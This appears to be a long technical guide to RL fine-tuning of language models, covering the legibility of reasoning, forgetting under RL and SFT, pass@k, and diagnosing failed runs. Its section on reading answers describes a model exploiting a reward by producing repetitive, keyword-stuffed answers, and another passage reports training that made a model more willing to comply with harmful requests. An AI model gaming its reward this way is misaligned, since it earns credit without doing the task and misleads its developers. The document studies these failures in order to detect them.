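Suppose people answer a question correctly 80% of the time, and a model writes exactly as they do, with the same reasoning for each answer, but answers correctly more often. Its drift is 0.43 at 99% accuracy and 1.34 at 99.99%. The drift grows without bound as accuracy approaches 100%, but the model gets nearly all the reward before then. A difference of 0.01 per token, by contrast, would add up to a drift of 10 over 1,000 tokens.

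All the drift in this example comes from the choice of answers, and a person might have written each piece of text. Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. On a problem people can't solve, most human reasoning leads to a wrong answer. A model that kept this reasoning and changed only the answers would put right answers after wrong arguments, so its words would no longer have their usual meaning.

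That reply does not cover a model that changes how often it uses each argument. The theorem assumes that people have some chance, however small, of writing a correct argument, so the model can learn to write that argument. If people solve the problem once in a million attempts, a model that solves it 99% of the time in the style of those rare successes has a drift of about 4.6. Training may fail to find such arguments, but the theorem does not imply that the model must write unreadable ones.

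A KL penalty also limits drift, at least for the policy that maximizes the penalized reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, that policy gives each answer at least $e^{-1/\beta}$ times its probability under the starting model, so its drift exceeds the starting model's by at most $1/\beta$. This limit is 2 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and 1,000 when $\beta$ is 0.001, the value DeepSeek used. Each replacement of the reference model allows up to the same amount of additional drift.

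Nobody has tested the third theorem directly, though Sullivan and Koller say they plan to. The language experiments come closest. Keeping the language consistent did not noticeably reduce the performance of DeepSeek's 7B model in mathematics and reduced it slightly in programming, while the Ukrainian Llama model lost 5 to 12 points. The theorem is compatible with both results, but it would also be compatible with a loss too small to measure. The results suggest that the size of the loss depends on the model and the restriction, so a team has to measure it.

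In a broader comparison, *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) gave weaker models unfinished reasoning from 12 reasoning models and recorded how well the weaker models completed the tasks. Across 84,000 pieces of reasoning, those from the highest-performing models and from the models that used the fewest tokens were among the least helpful. This fits a trade-off between ability and legibility, but the models differ in many ways besides RL. A strong model may also write in ordinary language but skip steps that it doesn't need and a weaker model does.

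### Choosing what to limit

Training on a learned reward is best monitored with a separate measure of quality that training does not optimise, such as fresh human comparisons or scores from a larger reward model. Plotting this measure against the KL divergence from the starting model shows where it peaks for a given method and data set. Training can then stop near the peak, with or without a KL penalty.

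With a checkable reward, a KL penalty is an imprecise way to keep text readable because it limits every kind of change. A $\beta$ of 0.5 would keep the drift small, but it would also stop a right answer with a starting probability of 10% from rising above 45%. A reward for the property that matters, such as the share of words in the user's language, still lets everything else change. Short runs with and without that reward will show how much it lowers performance on the tasks in question. They should include problems as hard as those planned for the full run, since the model in the Korean experiment didn't switch languages until the problems became harder.

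Researchers need to read samples of the reasoning throughout the run, because accuracy can rise while the text deteriorates. If the samples turn to nonsense, the first thing to try is running the same checkpoint on another inference engine.

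## Testing what the model has forgotten and what carries over

The reward curve of an RL run shows progress only on the training task. It can rise while the model gets worse at following instructions or writing code, and it doesn't show whether the new skill works on other kinds of problems.

### What to measure

A test suite needs new problems from the training task, unrelated tasks that the model could already do before training, and tasks that differ from the training task in one known way. For example, all face cards in a card game might count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in testing. If the score collapses, the model has memorised the old rule instead of learning to apply whichever rule is in the prompt.

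*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) calls the rise in accuracy on the new task the *gain* and the average fall on the other tasks the *drop*. The two should be read together, because a method can nearly always reduce the drop by learning less of the new task.

The format of the tests also matters, because multiple-choice tests can miss most of the damage. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tool use with a high learning rate. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 71.8% to 70.5%, while its score on IFEval, which checks whether written answers follow instructions, fell from 73.3% to 40.1%. At the highest learning rate they tried, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests with written answers and by 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed options.

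The suite can still be small. Joshi and colleagues used nine categories of earlier abilities and looked for sets of three that would have led them to choose the same training settings as all nine did. For chemistry questions, one such set was MMLU, a mathematics test and a test of refusing harmful requests. The same three tests then led to the right settings for two other tasks.

### RL and SFT at equal accuracy

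In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) asked whether RL forgets less than SFT when both learn the new task equally well. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. For RL, they used GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty. For SFT, they used correct answers from stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. They measured the model's earlier abilities on six unrelated benchmarks.

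They ran each method dozens of times with different learning rates and batch sizes, then compared the best trade-offs each achieved between learning the new task and keeping earlier abilities. The earlier abilities hardly changed as RL raised accuracy on the new task, but they declined with SFT, most sharply in mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large drop.

RL trains on the model's own fresh answers, and it also lowers the probability of wrong ones. Either could protect earlier abilities, so Shenfeld and colleagues trained on the chemistry questions with all four combinations:

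| Source of the answers | Right and wrong answers | Right answers only |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | GRPO | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 |
| Other models, in advance | SimPO | SFT |

SimPO is a relative of DPO that trains a model to make right answers more likely than wrong ones. REINFORCE with these rewards amounts to SFT on the correct answers among the model's latest samples. REINFORCE preserved earlier abilities about as well as GRPO did, while SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT. On this task, then, the difference in forgetting came from the source of the answers rather than from penalties on wrong answers.

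### Distance from the starting model as a predictor

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting regardless of the training method. The best predictor they found was $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{starting model}\,\|\,\text{trained model})$, averaged over prompts from the new task. A team can measure it during training without any data from the old tasks.

They established this mainly on a toy problem, because testing it required hundreds of runs. A small network learned to label images of handwritten digits, and any even label was correct for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one, so many ways of labelling were equally correct. The network had also learned to recognise clothing, and they measured forgetting by how much of that ability it lost. A quadratic curve in the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2=0.96$), and the points for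 RL and SFT lay on the same curve. The size of the weight change explained between 34% and 58%, depending on how they measured it. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

The toy problem also allowed a test of cause and effect. Suppose the starting network labels an image of an even digit as 4 with probability 0.5, 8 with probability 0.1 and 5 with probability 0.4. Removing the wrong label, 5, and rescaling gives 0.83 for 4 and 0.17 for 8. Of all policies that are always right, this one has the lowest $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{trained}\,\|\,\text{starting})$, at $\log(1/0.6)$ or 0.51. Always labelling the image 8 is just as accurate but has a divergence of 2.3.

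SFT on labels drawn in these rescaled proportions caused less forgetting than RL and gave the best trade-off in the toy experiments. This is good evidence that the distance matters more than the algorithm, since the algorithm was still SFT and only the labels had changed.

### How near does RL stay?

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that policy gradient with rewards of 1 and 0 converges to the always-right policy nearest to the starting one. The theorem measures distance as $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{trained}\,\|\,\text{starting})$, the opposite direction from the one used in the predictor. This difference matters little for single labels, because among policies with the same small error rate, the rescaled proportions are nearest to the starting policy in both directions. When a network cannot represent those proportions, the nearest policy can depend on the direction.

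The proof treats each update as filtering out the wrong answers and then fitting the policy to the rest. It assumes that the fit is almost exact and that the family of policies has a geometric property that neural networks generally lack.

Ordinary gradient steps don't fit the filtered answers exactly. In the example above, suppose training adjusts the three labels' scores directly, in small steps along the average gradient. Each correct label's score rises in proportion to the label's current probability, so 4 gains faster than 8. By the time the network is right 99% of the time, 4 has a probability of about 0.96 and 8 has about 0.03, far from the 0.83 and 0.17 of the nearest policy. RL still ends up much closer to the start than SFT on the label 8 would, but it loses most of the variety in its answers.

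Shenfeld and colleagues also did not test online RL with off-policy samples, so their results don't establish that a large asynchronous run training on old samples protects earlier abilities equally well.

### How fresh the answers must be

Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion about on-policy data with other models and tasks. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on IFEval, MMLU and the number puzzle Countdown. The table gives gain and drop in percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, where a negative drop is an improvement:

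| New task | SFT on a 70B model's answers, gain / drop | REINFORCE, gain / drop | GRPO, gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

REINFORCE learned less than GRPO but forgot little, so GRPO's way of computing advantages doesn't explain the protection against forgetting. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO also made little difference, except for the Llama models on IFEval.

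Sampling answers from the starting model and keeping the correct ones produces exactly the rescaled proportions that worked well for the digit labels in the toy experiment. But in their language-model experiments, SFT on such answers caused severe forgetting. After training this way on MMLU, Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks, more than the 28.9 it lost after training on a stronger model's answers.

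After this training, the model's KL divergence from the starting model was 39.3, compared with 4.1 after GRPO. Training on data close to the starting model therefore doesn't keep the trained model close to it, probably because stored answers become off-policy once the weights change, as in the earlier test on Qwen3-32B's own answers.

Generating new answers at the start of every epoch removed most of the forgetting in Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and accuracy on the new task matched or exceeded that of ordinary SFT. The answers therefore don't have to come from the latest version of the model, which is encouraging for runs with a moderate lag. On-policy distillation may also reduce forgetting. *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens*, by nrehiew, reports a small code-editing experiment in which a student that learned from an SFT-trained teacher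 scored 29.7% on general programming problems, slightly above the teacher's 28.6%.

Chen and colleagues use a one-dimensional simulation to explain why RL forgets less than SFT. SFT minimises the forward KL, which spreads probability over the whole target, while RL minimises the reverse KL, which concentrates probability on part of it. When the simulated policy was a single bell curve, RL forgot more, as these objectives would suggest. When the policy had one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task, minimising the reverse KL moved the second peak and left the first alone, while minimising the forward KL took probability from the old peak to cover the new target. RL also forgot when the new target was far away.

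### Gentler settings for SFT

In November 2026, Joshi and colleagues disputed that SFT has to cause forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tool use with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ and batches of 64, and separately with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and batches of 16. The second model scored 1.03 points lower on tool use, a difference of one example on the 97-example test, but 9.27 points higher on earlier abilities. On those abilities, it scored only 1.4 points below the starting model.

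The smaller batches matter because they allow more updates in the same number of epochs, so the model can make the changes it needs in small steps. Choosing settings only by accuracy on the new task would have favoured the harsher setting, even though its advantage was too small to measure reliably.

They also reran the strongest evidence from *Retaining by Doing*. Each cell below gives the change on the new task and then the change in earlier abilities, in percentage points:

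| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

Most of the forgetting in the first column came from the training settings. In these reruns, SFT on the 8B model used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ in the original setting, while GRPO used $5\times10^{-6}$, so the original comparison varied both the method and the learning rate. Chen and colleagues also tried a lower learning rate when training on the model's own initial answers, and found that the model learned too little even with more epochs. They did not combine the lower rate with smaller batches.

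GRPO still has an advantage on the 1B model, where it kept almost all the earlier abilities, while gentler SFT lost about 3 to 4 points. A similar advantage appeared when Joshi and colleagues trained the 7B Qwen model on US bar exam questions. They compared SFT with self-distillation, an on-policy method in which the teacher is a copy of the model that is given a worked answer. With the loss of earlier abilities limited to 3 points, SFT gained 7.3 points and self-distillation gained 18.5. On chemistry and tool use, the two methods gained about the same under that limit.

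### Which claims survive

The reruns show that training on another author's answers doesn't have to destroy earlier abilities. With suitable settings, SFT matched GRPO on the 8B model's MMLU task. The results are still consistent with the narrower claim that on-policy training is safer. Self-distillation tolerated a wider range of learning rates than SFT and usually lost less when the settings were too harsh. But choosing settings only for the highest chemistry score lowered its performance on earlier abilities by an extra 3.2 points, compared with 7.1 for SFT.

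The objection applies less directly to *RL's Razor*. Shenfeld and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size for SFT, including $10^{-5}$ with batches of 16, and still found that high accuracy in chemistry required substantial forgetting at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. With a setting inside that range, Joshi and colleagues got a gain of 34.6 points in chemistry for a drop of 1.4. They also had trouble reproducing the amount of forgetting reported in a later paper from Shenfeld's group, and they don't know why. The size of the advantage in *RL's Razor* remains uncertain until someone reruns both experiments with the same data and code.

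Joshi and colleagues report no KL divergences, so their results don't show whether KL predicts forgetting. Gentle SFT may work because it keeps the model close to its starting point. If so, distance from that point causes the forgetting, and on-policy data is one of several ways to limit that distance. The toy experiment with the nearest labels supports this explanation, but evidence from language models is mixed.

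Across all their models, methods and tasks, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the KL divergence and the drop. Within a task, GRPO always had both the lowest divergence and the smallest drop, but the divergence was much less reliable for comparing tasks. For the 1.5B Qwen model, GRPO on Countdown gave a divergence of 34.9 and a drop of 0.9 points, while SFT on the model's own MMLU answers gave a divergence of 3.0 and a drop of 14.0 points. They estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, but noise is unlikely to explain a reversal of that size. Teams can use KL to compare checkpoints and settings on one task, but no single threshold is safe for every task.

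For now, a team has to test the model's earlier abilities directly, because the size of the change in the weights isn't a reliable measure of forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found that it predicted forgetting poorly, and Joshi and colleagues saw no clear difference in it between runs with catastrophic forgetting and runs without it.

### Replaying earlier tasks

A model that learns many tasks one after another can forget a little of the earlier ones each time. *Replay* mixes some examples from earlier tasks into the training data for the next one. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the original answers in those examples with answers from the model's latest checkpoint. A scorer ranks the new answers, and only the best go into the next round of ordinary SFT.

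They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on eight tasks, including summarising meetings, completing code and simplifying German news. *Backward transfer* is the average change in accuracy on the earlier tasks between the moment the model finished learning each one and the end of the whole sequence. The replayed examples amounted to 1% of the new data:

| Training | Backward transfer | Final average accuracy |
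|---|---|---|
| SFT without replay | −13.93 | 55.0% |
| Replay of the original answers | −4.27 | 62.6% |
| Replay of the model's own best answers | −2.29 | 65.5% |
| Self-distillation | −1.00 | 61.2% |

Self-distillation forgot least but learned some tasks badly, especially summarising meetings, so its final accuracy was lower than with either kind of replay.

With 10% replay, backward transfer was −1.37 for the original answers and −0.65 for the model's own best answers. When the researchers replayed the model's own worst answers instead, it fell to −3.47. Filtering the answers for quality therefore matters at least as much as sampling them from the model. The two better kinds of replay had almost equal final averages at this level, at 66.1% and 65.9%, so the model's own answers help mainly when there is room for only a few old examples. All the runs used one learning rate, and settings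 chosen for retention might narrow the gaps further.

### Does RL generalise better than SFT?

The slogan of this debate, "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", comes from Chu and colleagues (2025). They compared the two methods on an arithmetic card game and a real-world navigation task (*Reasoning Before Translation*, 2026). Accuracy on unfamiliar versions of the tasks declined continuously during SFT, according to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026). Huan and colleagues (2025) then reported a similar contrast for models trained on mathematics, with RL improving other abilities more than SFT did.

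Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, suspected that such SFT runs had stopped too early. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on long mathematical reasoning generated by a 32B model. After one epoch, they too found a large improvement in mathematics but little or no benefit elsewhere. With more training, scores on other subjects dipped, recovered and then passed those of the starting model. This matches the disruption and recovery described earlier for SFT on a teacher's text.

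Their next test held the number of updates at 640 and varied how often the model saw each example:

| Training data | AIME 2024 | Science (GPQA) | Programming | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 44.1% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
| 20,000 examples, once | 48.0% | 46.8% | 45.4% | 59.8% |
| 2,500 examples, eight times | 61.7% | 59.9% | 51.7% | 63.4% |
| 20,000 examples, eight times | 66.0% | 63.3% | 55.1% | 68.9% |

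The last row used batches eight times as large. In the two rows above it, repetition helped more than variety for the same amount of training, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the model were memorising its training data. A team that tested the one-pass model on science would have concluded that SFT on mathematics barely transfers.

Habits of reasoning may transfer more than mathematics does. Training on long solutions to Countdown, which needs only arithmetic, raised the same model's science score to 53.0% and its programming score to 43.8%. Smaller models gained little or got worse, and they tended to copy the length of the reasoning without its usefulness. The larger model also became more willing to comply with harmful requests, often after reasoning that the request had an educational purpose. This effect was much larger when the training data included the reasoning text,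 so a team that trains on reasoning should run safety tests even if all its data is mathematics.

### Giving SFT as much data as RL

GRPO with eight answers per prompt learns from eight times as much text as SFT with one answer. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed this difference in stages. RL on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 42.7% to 50.9% on mathematics tests and from 33.8% to 43.8% on twelve tests of general reasoning. SFT with one correct answer per prompt matched RL in mathematics but not in general reasoning.

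When SFT trained on as many correct answers as RL had seen, about 39,000, it came close to RL on the general tests. Adding about 98,000 wrong answers, to match the total number RL had seen, brought SFT level with RL. Wrong answers can still contain sound steps, which may be why they helped. SFT generalised better than RL when it trained on the best mixture, in which 90% of the answers came from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B.

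That result shows that SFT can pass on what a model learned through RL. Shenfeld and colleagues also saw this when SFT on an RL-trained model's answers gave the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as RL. The result doesn't make RL unnecessary, because most of the best data came from a model already trained with RL.

On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general reasoning with up to ten options, the starting model scored 9.2%, the RL-trained model 45.7%, and the model trained on one answer per prompt from Qwen3-14B only 1.1%. Random guessing would give about 10%, so a score of 1.1% almost certainly means that the grading software couldn't find an answer in the expected form. Part of the apparent generalisation on this test is therefore a matter of format, and counting unreadable answers separately from wrong ones would show how much.

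Data selection can also reverse the ranking of SFT and RL. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) reports that removing the hardest training examples made SFT generalise better than RL in models that process images as well as text.

RL also needs suitable training data. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-layer transformer that must follow a chain of connected points to its end and is rewarded only for naming the right endpoint. If enough training problems start near the end of the chain, the model provably learns to move one point at a time, and this method also works on longer chains than those in training. Without such easy problems, learning becomes infeasible as the chains get longer, because the model almost never reaches the right endpoint by a method worth reinforcing.

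"SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" is thus a fair description of some short SFT runs on narrow data, but not a general rule about the two methods. A comparison has to give both methods enough data and training, and check that the tests can parse the models' answers.

### Measuring variety with pass@k

A model can keep its accuracy on every test and still lose variety. The usual test for this loss is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$.

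Suppose a test has two problems. The starting model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 5%. After RL, the rates are 90% and 0.1%:

| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.5% | 77.8% | 100.0% |
| After RL | 45.1% | 50.8% | 61.3% |

RL more than doubled the score for a single attempt, but the model has nearly stopped solving the second problem. A full account needs both kinds of score. The single-attempt score suits a user who receives one answer, and scores over many attempts suit a system that can generate many answers and check them.

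Success rates have to come from samples. With $n$ attempts at a problem, of which $c$ are right, the standard unbiased estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. With four attempts and one success, for example, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

At large $k$, lucky guesses can affect the results. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed evenly among them would be right once in a thousand attempts on average, and would have a 23% chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts. The second problem in the example has the same success rate after RL. The only way to tell a rare ability from luck is to read some of the successful solutions.

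### Sharper choices or new abilities?

Yue and colleagues (2025) found that starting models catch up with their RL-trained versions in pass@k when $k$ is large, which suggests that RL mainly raises the probability of solutions the model could already find. *ProRL* (2025) argues instead that RL can add abilities if it runs for long enough. Cui and colleagues (2025) documented a sharp fall in entropy during RL, which would explain why extra attempts help an RL-trained model less. The digit example above shows how entropy can fall even when two answers are both right, because the more common one gets the larger push.

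In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained with GRPO, testing both on 120 AIME problems. RL raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3% and pass@16 from 30.0% to 40.0%, so the base model was still behind at 16 attempts. RL also made the openings of answers less varied. Sixteen answers from the base model began in 15.6 different ways on average, compared with 3.2 for the RL-trained model, which usually began with "Alright, I have this problem".

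If RL only sharpened the starting model's preferences, sharpening them without RL should have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues sampled whole answers in proportion to the fourth power of their original probability, which strongly favours answers that were already likely. This raised the accuracy of three starting models by 2 to 4 points on MATH-500 but gave no consistent improvement on AIME.

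Then they let the starting model write the answers and substituted the RL-trained model's favourite token wherever the two models had different favourites. This happened at about 4% of positions:

| How the starting model wrote its answers | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Unaided | 10.0% |
| Beginning with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with its own favourite token at each disagreement | 14.7% |
| With the RL-trained model's token at each disagreement | 18.4% |
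| RL-trained model alone | 19.3% |

The replacements recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL, so most of what the model learned from RL is in a small number of decisions. These decisions affect much more than 4% of the text, because each token changes the prefix for everything after it. The average answer grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217.

Whether this counts as a new ability depends on the definition. The starting model could carry out nearly all the steps, which favours the view that RL draws on existing skills. But making its most likely choices even more likely would not have produced the key decisions, so the change isn't "sharpening" in the strict sense. The experiment covers one RL run in depth and two other pairs of models on easier problems, and it can't rule out that longer training adds more.

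The mixed method also kept more variety. At 256 attempts it solved 67.5% of the problems, while the RL-trained model solved 61.4%. The RL-trained model had therefore lost useful variety at positions where its most likely token was the same as the starting model's. The mixed method takes too much compute for ordinary use because it runs both models at every token, but a team can look for this loss by plotting pass@k for the starting model and several checkpoints. If pass@1 is still rising while pass@64 falls, an earlier checkpoint may be better for any system that checks many answers.

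## Finding the cause when a run fails

When the reward in a run rises and then falls, the fault may lie in the reward, the data, the sampling and training engines, the age of the samples or the size of the updates. The reward curve alone rarely shows which. Diagnosis starts with the easiest checks, which are reading the model's answers, scoring them with a separate evaluator and going through the logged measurements. The next step is to compare the sampler's and the trainer's probabilities at identical weights. If the cause is still unclear, an engineer can repeat part of the run without policy lag, and then train on problems the model already solves some of the time.

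Rewards fluctuate from batch to batch, so it helps to decide in advance what counts as a failure. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) defines a collapse as the reward falling below half its current value within 50 updates and staying there for at least 10 updates in a row. This rule would miss a slow decline, but regular tests on a fixed set of problems would reveal it. Those tests also show whether the reward has fallen only because the training problems have become harder.

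### Reading the answers

If the reward rises while a separate evaluator's score falls, the model is probably exploiting the reward. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a typical case that develops over about 100 steps. The reward gives credit for surface features such as length or keywords, and the answers degenerate into repetitive loops that still earn that credit. If both scores fall, exploitation is unlikely to be the main problem. An evaluator with the same weakness as the reward would miss the exploitation, so a person should also read some of the highest-scoring answers.

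As in the distillation tests described earlier, the model's answers need to be read even when the training loss is falling. In *SWE-OPD* (2026), a student learned coding by on-policy distillation, and its answers became more and more repetitive while its loss kept falling overall.

Reading the answers also exposes faults outside the algorithm, such as empty tool calls. If test answers have many format errors and training answers have none, the training and test programs probably use different chat templates. Comparing the token IDs each program produces for the same prompt will show whether they do.

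### What the KL estimates can miss

Most of the useful measurements use the importance ratio $r$, with the sampler's recorded probability as the denominator. The documentation of the training framework SWIFT, SWIFT's *Training-Inference-Mismatch*, gives two estimates of $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{sampler}\,\|\,\text{trainer})$. Each is an average over the sampled tokens of one of these quantities:

$$k_1=-\log r,\qquad k_3=r-1-\log r$$

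Both estimates are right on average, but $k_1$ can be negative for a single token, so opposite changes, such as ratios of 2 and 0.5, cancel. For those ratios, $k_3$ is 0.31 and 0.19, which average 0.25. Neither estimate works if the ratio's denominator is the trainer's own recomputed probability, which is why both stayed flat in the VeXact study while the reward was already falling.

Averaging the difference over all tokens can also hide the few that matter most. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a multimodal model, traces many collapses to a few tokens in an answer, or even one. The sampler gave such a token a probability above 0.4 and the trainer gave it about 0.01, while for other tokens the two probabilities differed by about 0.001. In a 1,000-token answer, one such token raises the average difference only from 0.001 to 0.0014. The largest gap in log-probability, here about 3.7, is much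 easier to notice.

The largest gap tends to grow with the number of tokens in a batch, so its trend at a constant batch size is more informative than its level. Qi and colleagues found that the mismatch grew beforehand in every method that collapsed in their tests.

No single level of mismatch separates safe runs from unsafe ones. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) cites a run by the company Fireworks in which the average KL was only about 0.013, yet clipping discarded about 45% of the tokens and the reward collapsed around step 20. A run with exactly matching engines clipped nothing and remained stable. In Jiang's own comparison, removing the mismatch did not meaningfully increase the reward, although the comparison lasted only 50 steps.

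### Clipped tokens and effective sample size

The share of clipped or masked tokens depends on the clipping or masking rule as much as on the policies. In *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking*, GRPO with the tightest of three token clips removed 0.24% of tokens early in training and 0.35% later, and the mismatch grew quickly. GSPO clipped between 8% and 15%, and its mismatch did not grow this way.

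The share of masked tokens can also fall while the gap between the engines widens. Guo, Sun and colleagues (2026), the Ring team at Ant Group, found this as training went on with their IcePop filter. Suppose that at first 1% of tokens have a ratio of 6 and the rest have a ratio of 1. A mask that accepts ratios from 0.5 to 5 removes the 1%, and the average gap in log-probability is 0.02. If half the tokens later have a ratio of 0.7 and half 1.3, the mask removes nothing, but the average gap is 0.31. When the team narrowed the accepted range, the gap grew dramatically.

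*Effective sample size* (ESS) estimates how many samples still contribute after importance weighting:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Four answers with weights of 1, 1, 1 and 5 have an effective sample size (ESS) of 64/28, or about 2.3. SWIFT divides this by the number of samples and reports 0.57. A low value means that a few samples dominate the update, but a high value doesn't show that the samples fit the trainer's distribution. Four weights of 0.01 give the maximum ESS of 4, although the trainer would hardly ever write those answers. Capping the weight of 5 at 2 raises the ESS to 3.6 without bringing the samples any closer to the trainer's distribution. It is best to compute the ESS before capping and to log the average weight too, which should be close to 1.

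### Gradient norm, entropy and length

The gradient norm combines signal and noise, as Zhang and colleagues point out in *Beyond Precision*, so a rise can come from either. The rise can also come too late to be a warning. In the VeXact study's run with recomputed probabilities, the reward began to fall well before the norm spiked. A norm of around a million on the first step is usually caused by a wrong setting. Verma traces this symptom to using GRPO's clipping range with GSPO, whose range is several hundred times narrower.

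Entropy can rise or fall before a collapse. Verma describes it falling from about 0.4 to below 0.05, until all the answers in a group are identical. YSS and colleagues found that it rose sharply in four combinations of model and data set. They estimated how each token's update would change the entropy and masked the updates that would raise it most. With this mask, all four runs remained stable. When they also masked updates that would lower entropy, collapse came earlier than with no mask. For Gemma 3 4B on MATH-500, it came at about step 250 instead of 500.

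These interventions are good evidence that rising entropy contributes to some failures, but they don't show what starts the rise. YSS and colleagues also chose settings that were prone to collapse. A moderate fall in entropy is normal in a successful run, because the model becomes more certain of its answers. The fall becomes a problem when the rewards within each group also stop varying.

The reward can fall because answers get longer and more of them reach the length limit before giving a result. Logging the share of cut-off answers distinguishes this from a loss of ability.

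### Comparing the engines at identical weights

The test for the engines is to load one checkpoint into both and give them the same stored token IDs, temperature and sampling limits. Both copies then have the same weights, so any gap comes from the software or its settings. In an asynchronous run, the logged gap also includes policy lag. The correction ratio described earlier excludes this lag if its numerator is computed with the weights that generated the sample.

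A large gap between the trainer and the sampler suggests that a mismatch between their engines may have caused the failure, and a short run with better-matched engines can confirm this. Qi and colleagues prevented the collapse by running the sampler in 32-bit precision while keeping the trainer in BF16. Generation took almost three times as long, which is impractical for a full run but acceptable for a test.

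A simple task can expose the same fault. In Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026), the reward was minus the length of the answer, so the best policy was to stop at once. A working setup should learn this in a few steps. Qwen3-0.6B failed to learn it when the trainer computed in 32 bits and the sampler in BF16, but succeeded when both used BF16. Rounding had moved some ratios past the clipping limits, so the clip removed gradients for tokens whose probability had not really changed.

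Raising the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ also made training succeed, although the mismatch remained. Fixing a run by changing the learning rate therefore doesn't identify what was wrong. Hugging Face found another failure at the lower rate when the weights themselves were in BF16, even with matching arithmetic, probably because BF16 rounds away an update of one millionth to a weight of 1.0.

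### Removing the lag

To test for lag, an engineer can restart the run from a checkpoint saved before the decline, empty the queue of old samples, copy the weights to the sampler after every update, and use each batch only once. The learning rate and the order of the problems should stay the same. A second restart with the original lag serves as a control. If the control doesn't fail either, the first restart may have avoided the failure by chance.

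If the run without lag still fails, something other than lag is enough to cause the failure. If it doesn't fail, lag contributed, perhaps by amplifying a small mismatch between the engines. Both restarts have to continue well past the original point of failure, because the collapse law that Song and colleagues found implies that a milder setting may only delay the failure.

### Training on problems that the model can solve

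A model may also stop improving because the remaining problems are too hard for it. Qi and colleagues designed a test that rules this out. They sampled 40 answers to each problem in MATH from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and kept the 1,460 problems that it solved in 20% to 80% of attempts. A sound setup should bring accuracy on these problems close to 100%, so they set the pass mark at 95%. The selection also provides a usable signal from the start, since even at a success rate of 20%, all eight answers in a group fail only 17% of the time.

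With BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one training program and 84% in another, then collapsed. Capping token weights raised the peaks to 82% and 88% but didn't prevent collapse. Masking whole answers reached 95%, though slowly. With FP16, the methods performed almost equally well, so a failure can come from the engines as well as from the loss.

Failing this test is strong evidence of a fault in the setup, because the model has already solved every problem several times. Passing it is weaker evidence that the setup is sound, because the test measures accuracy on the training problems, which a model could partly memorise, and doesn't cover long tasks with tools.

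### Symptoms and deciding tests

The table combines these tests with symptoms from Verma's catalogue of failures:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises, separate score falls | Exploitation of the reward | Read the highest-scoring answers |
| Format errors in testing but not in training | Different chat templates | Compare the token IDs of one prompt |
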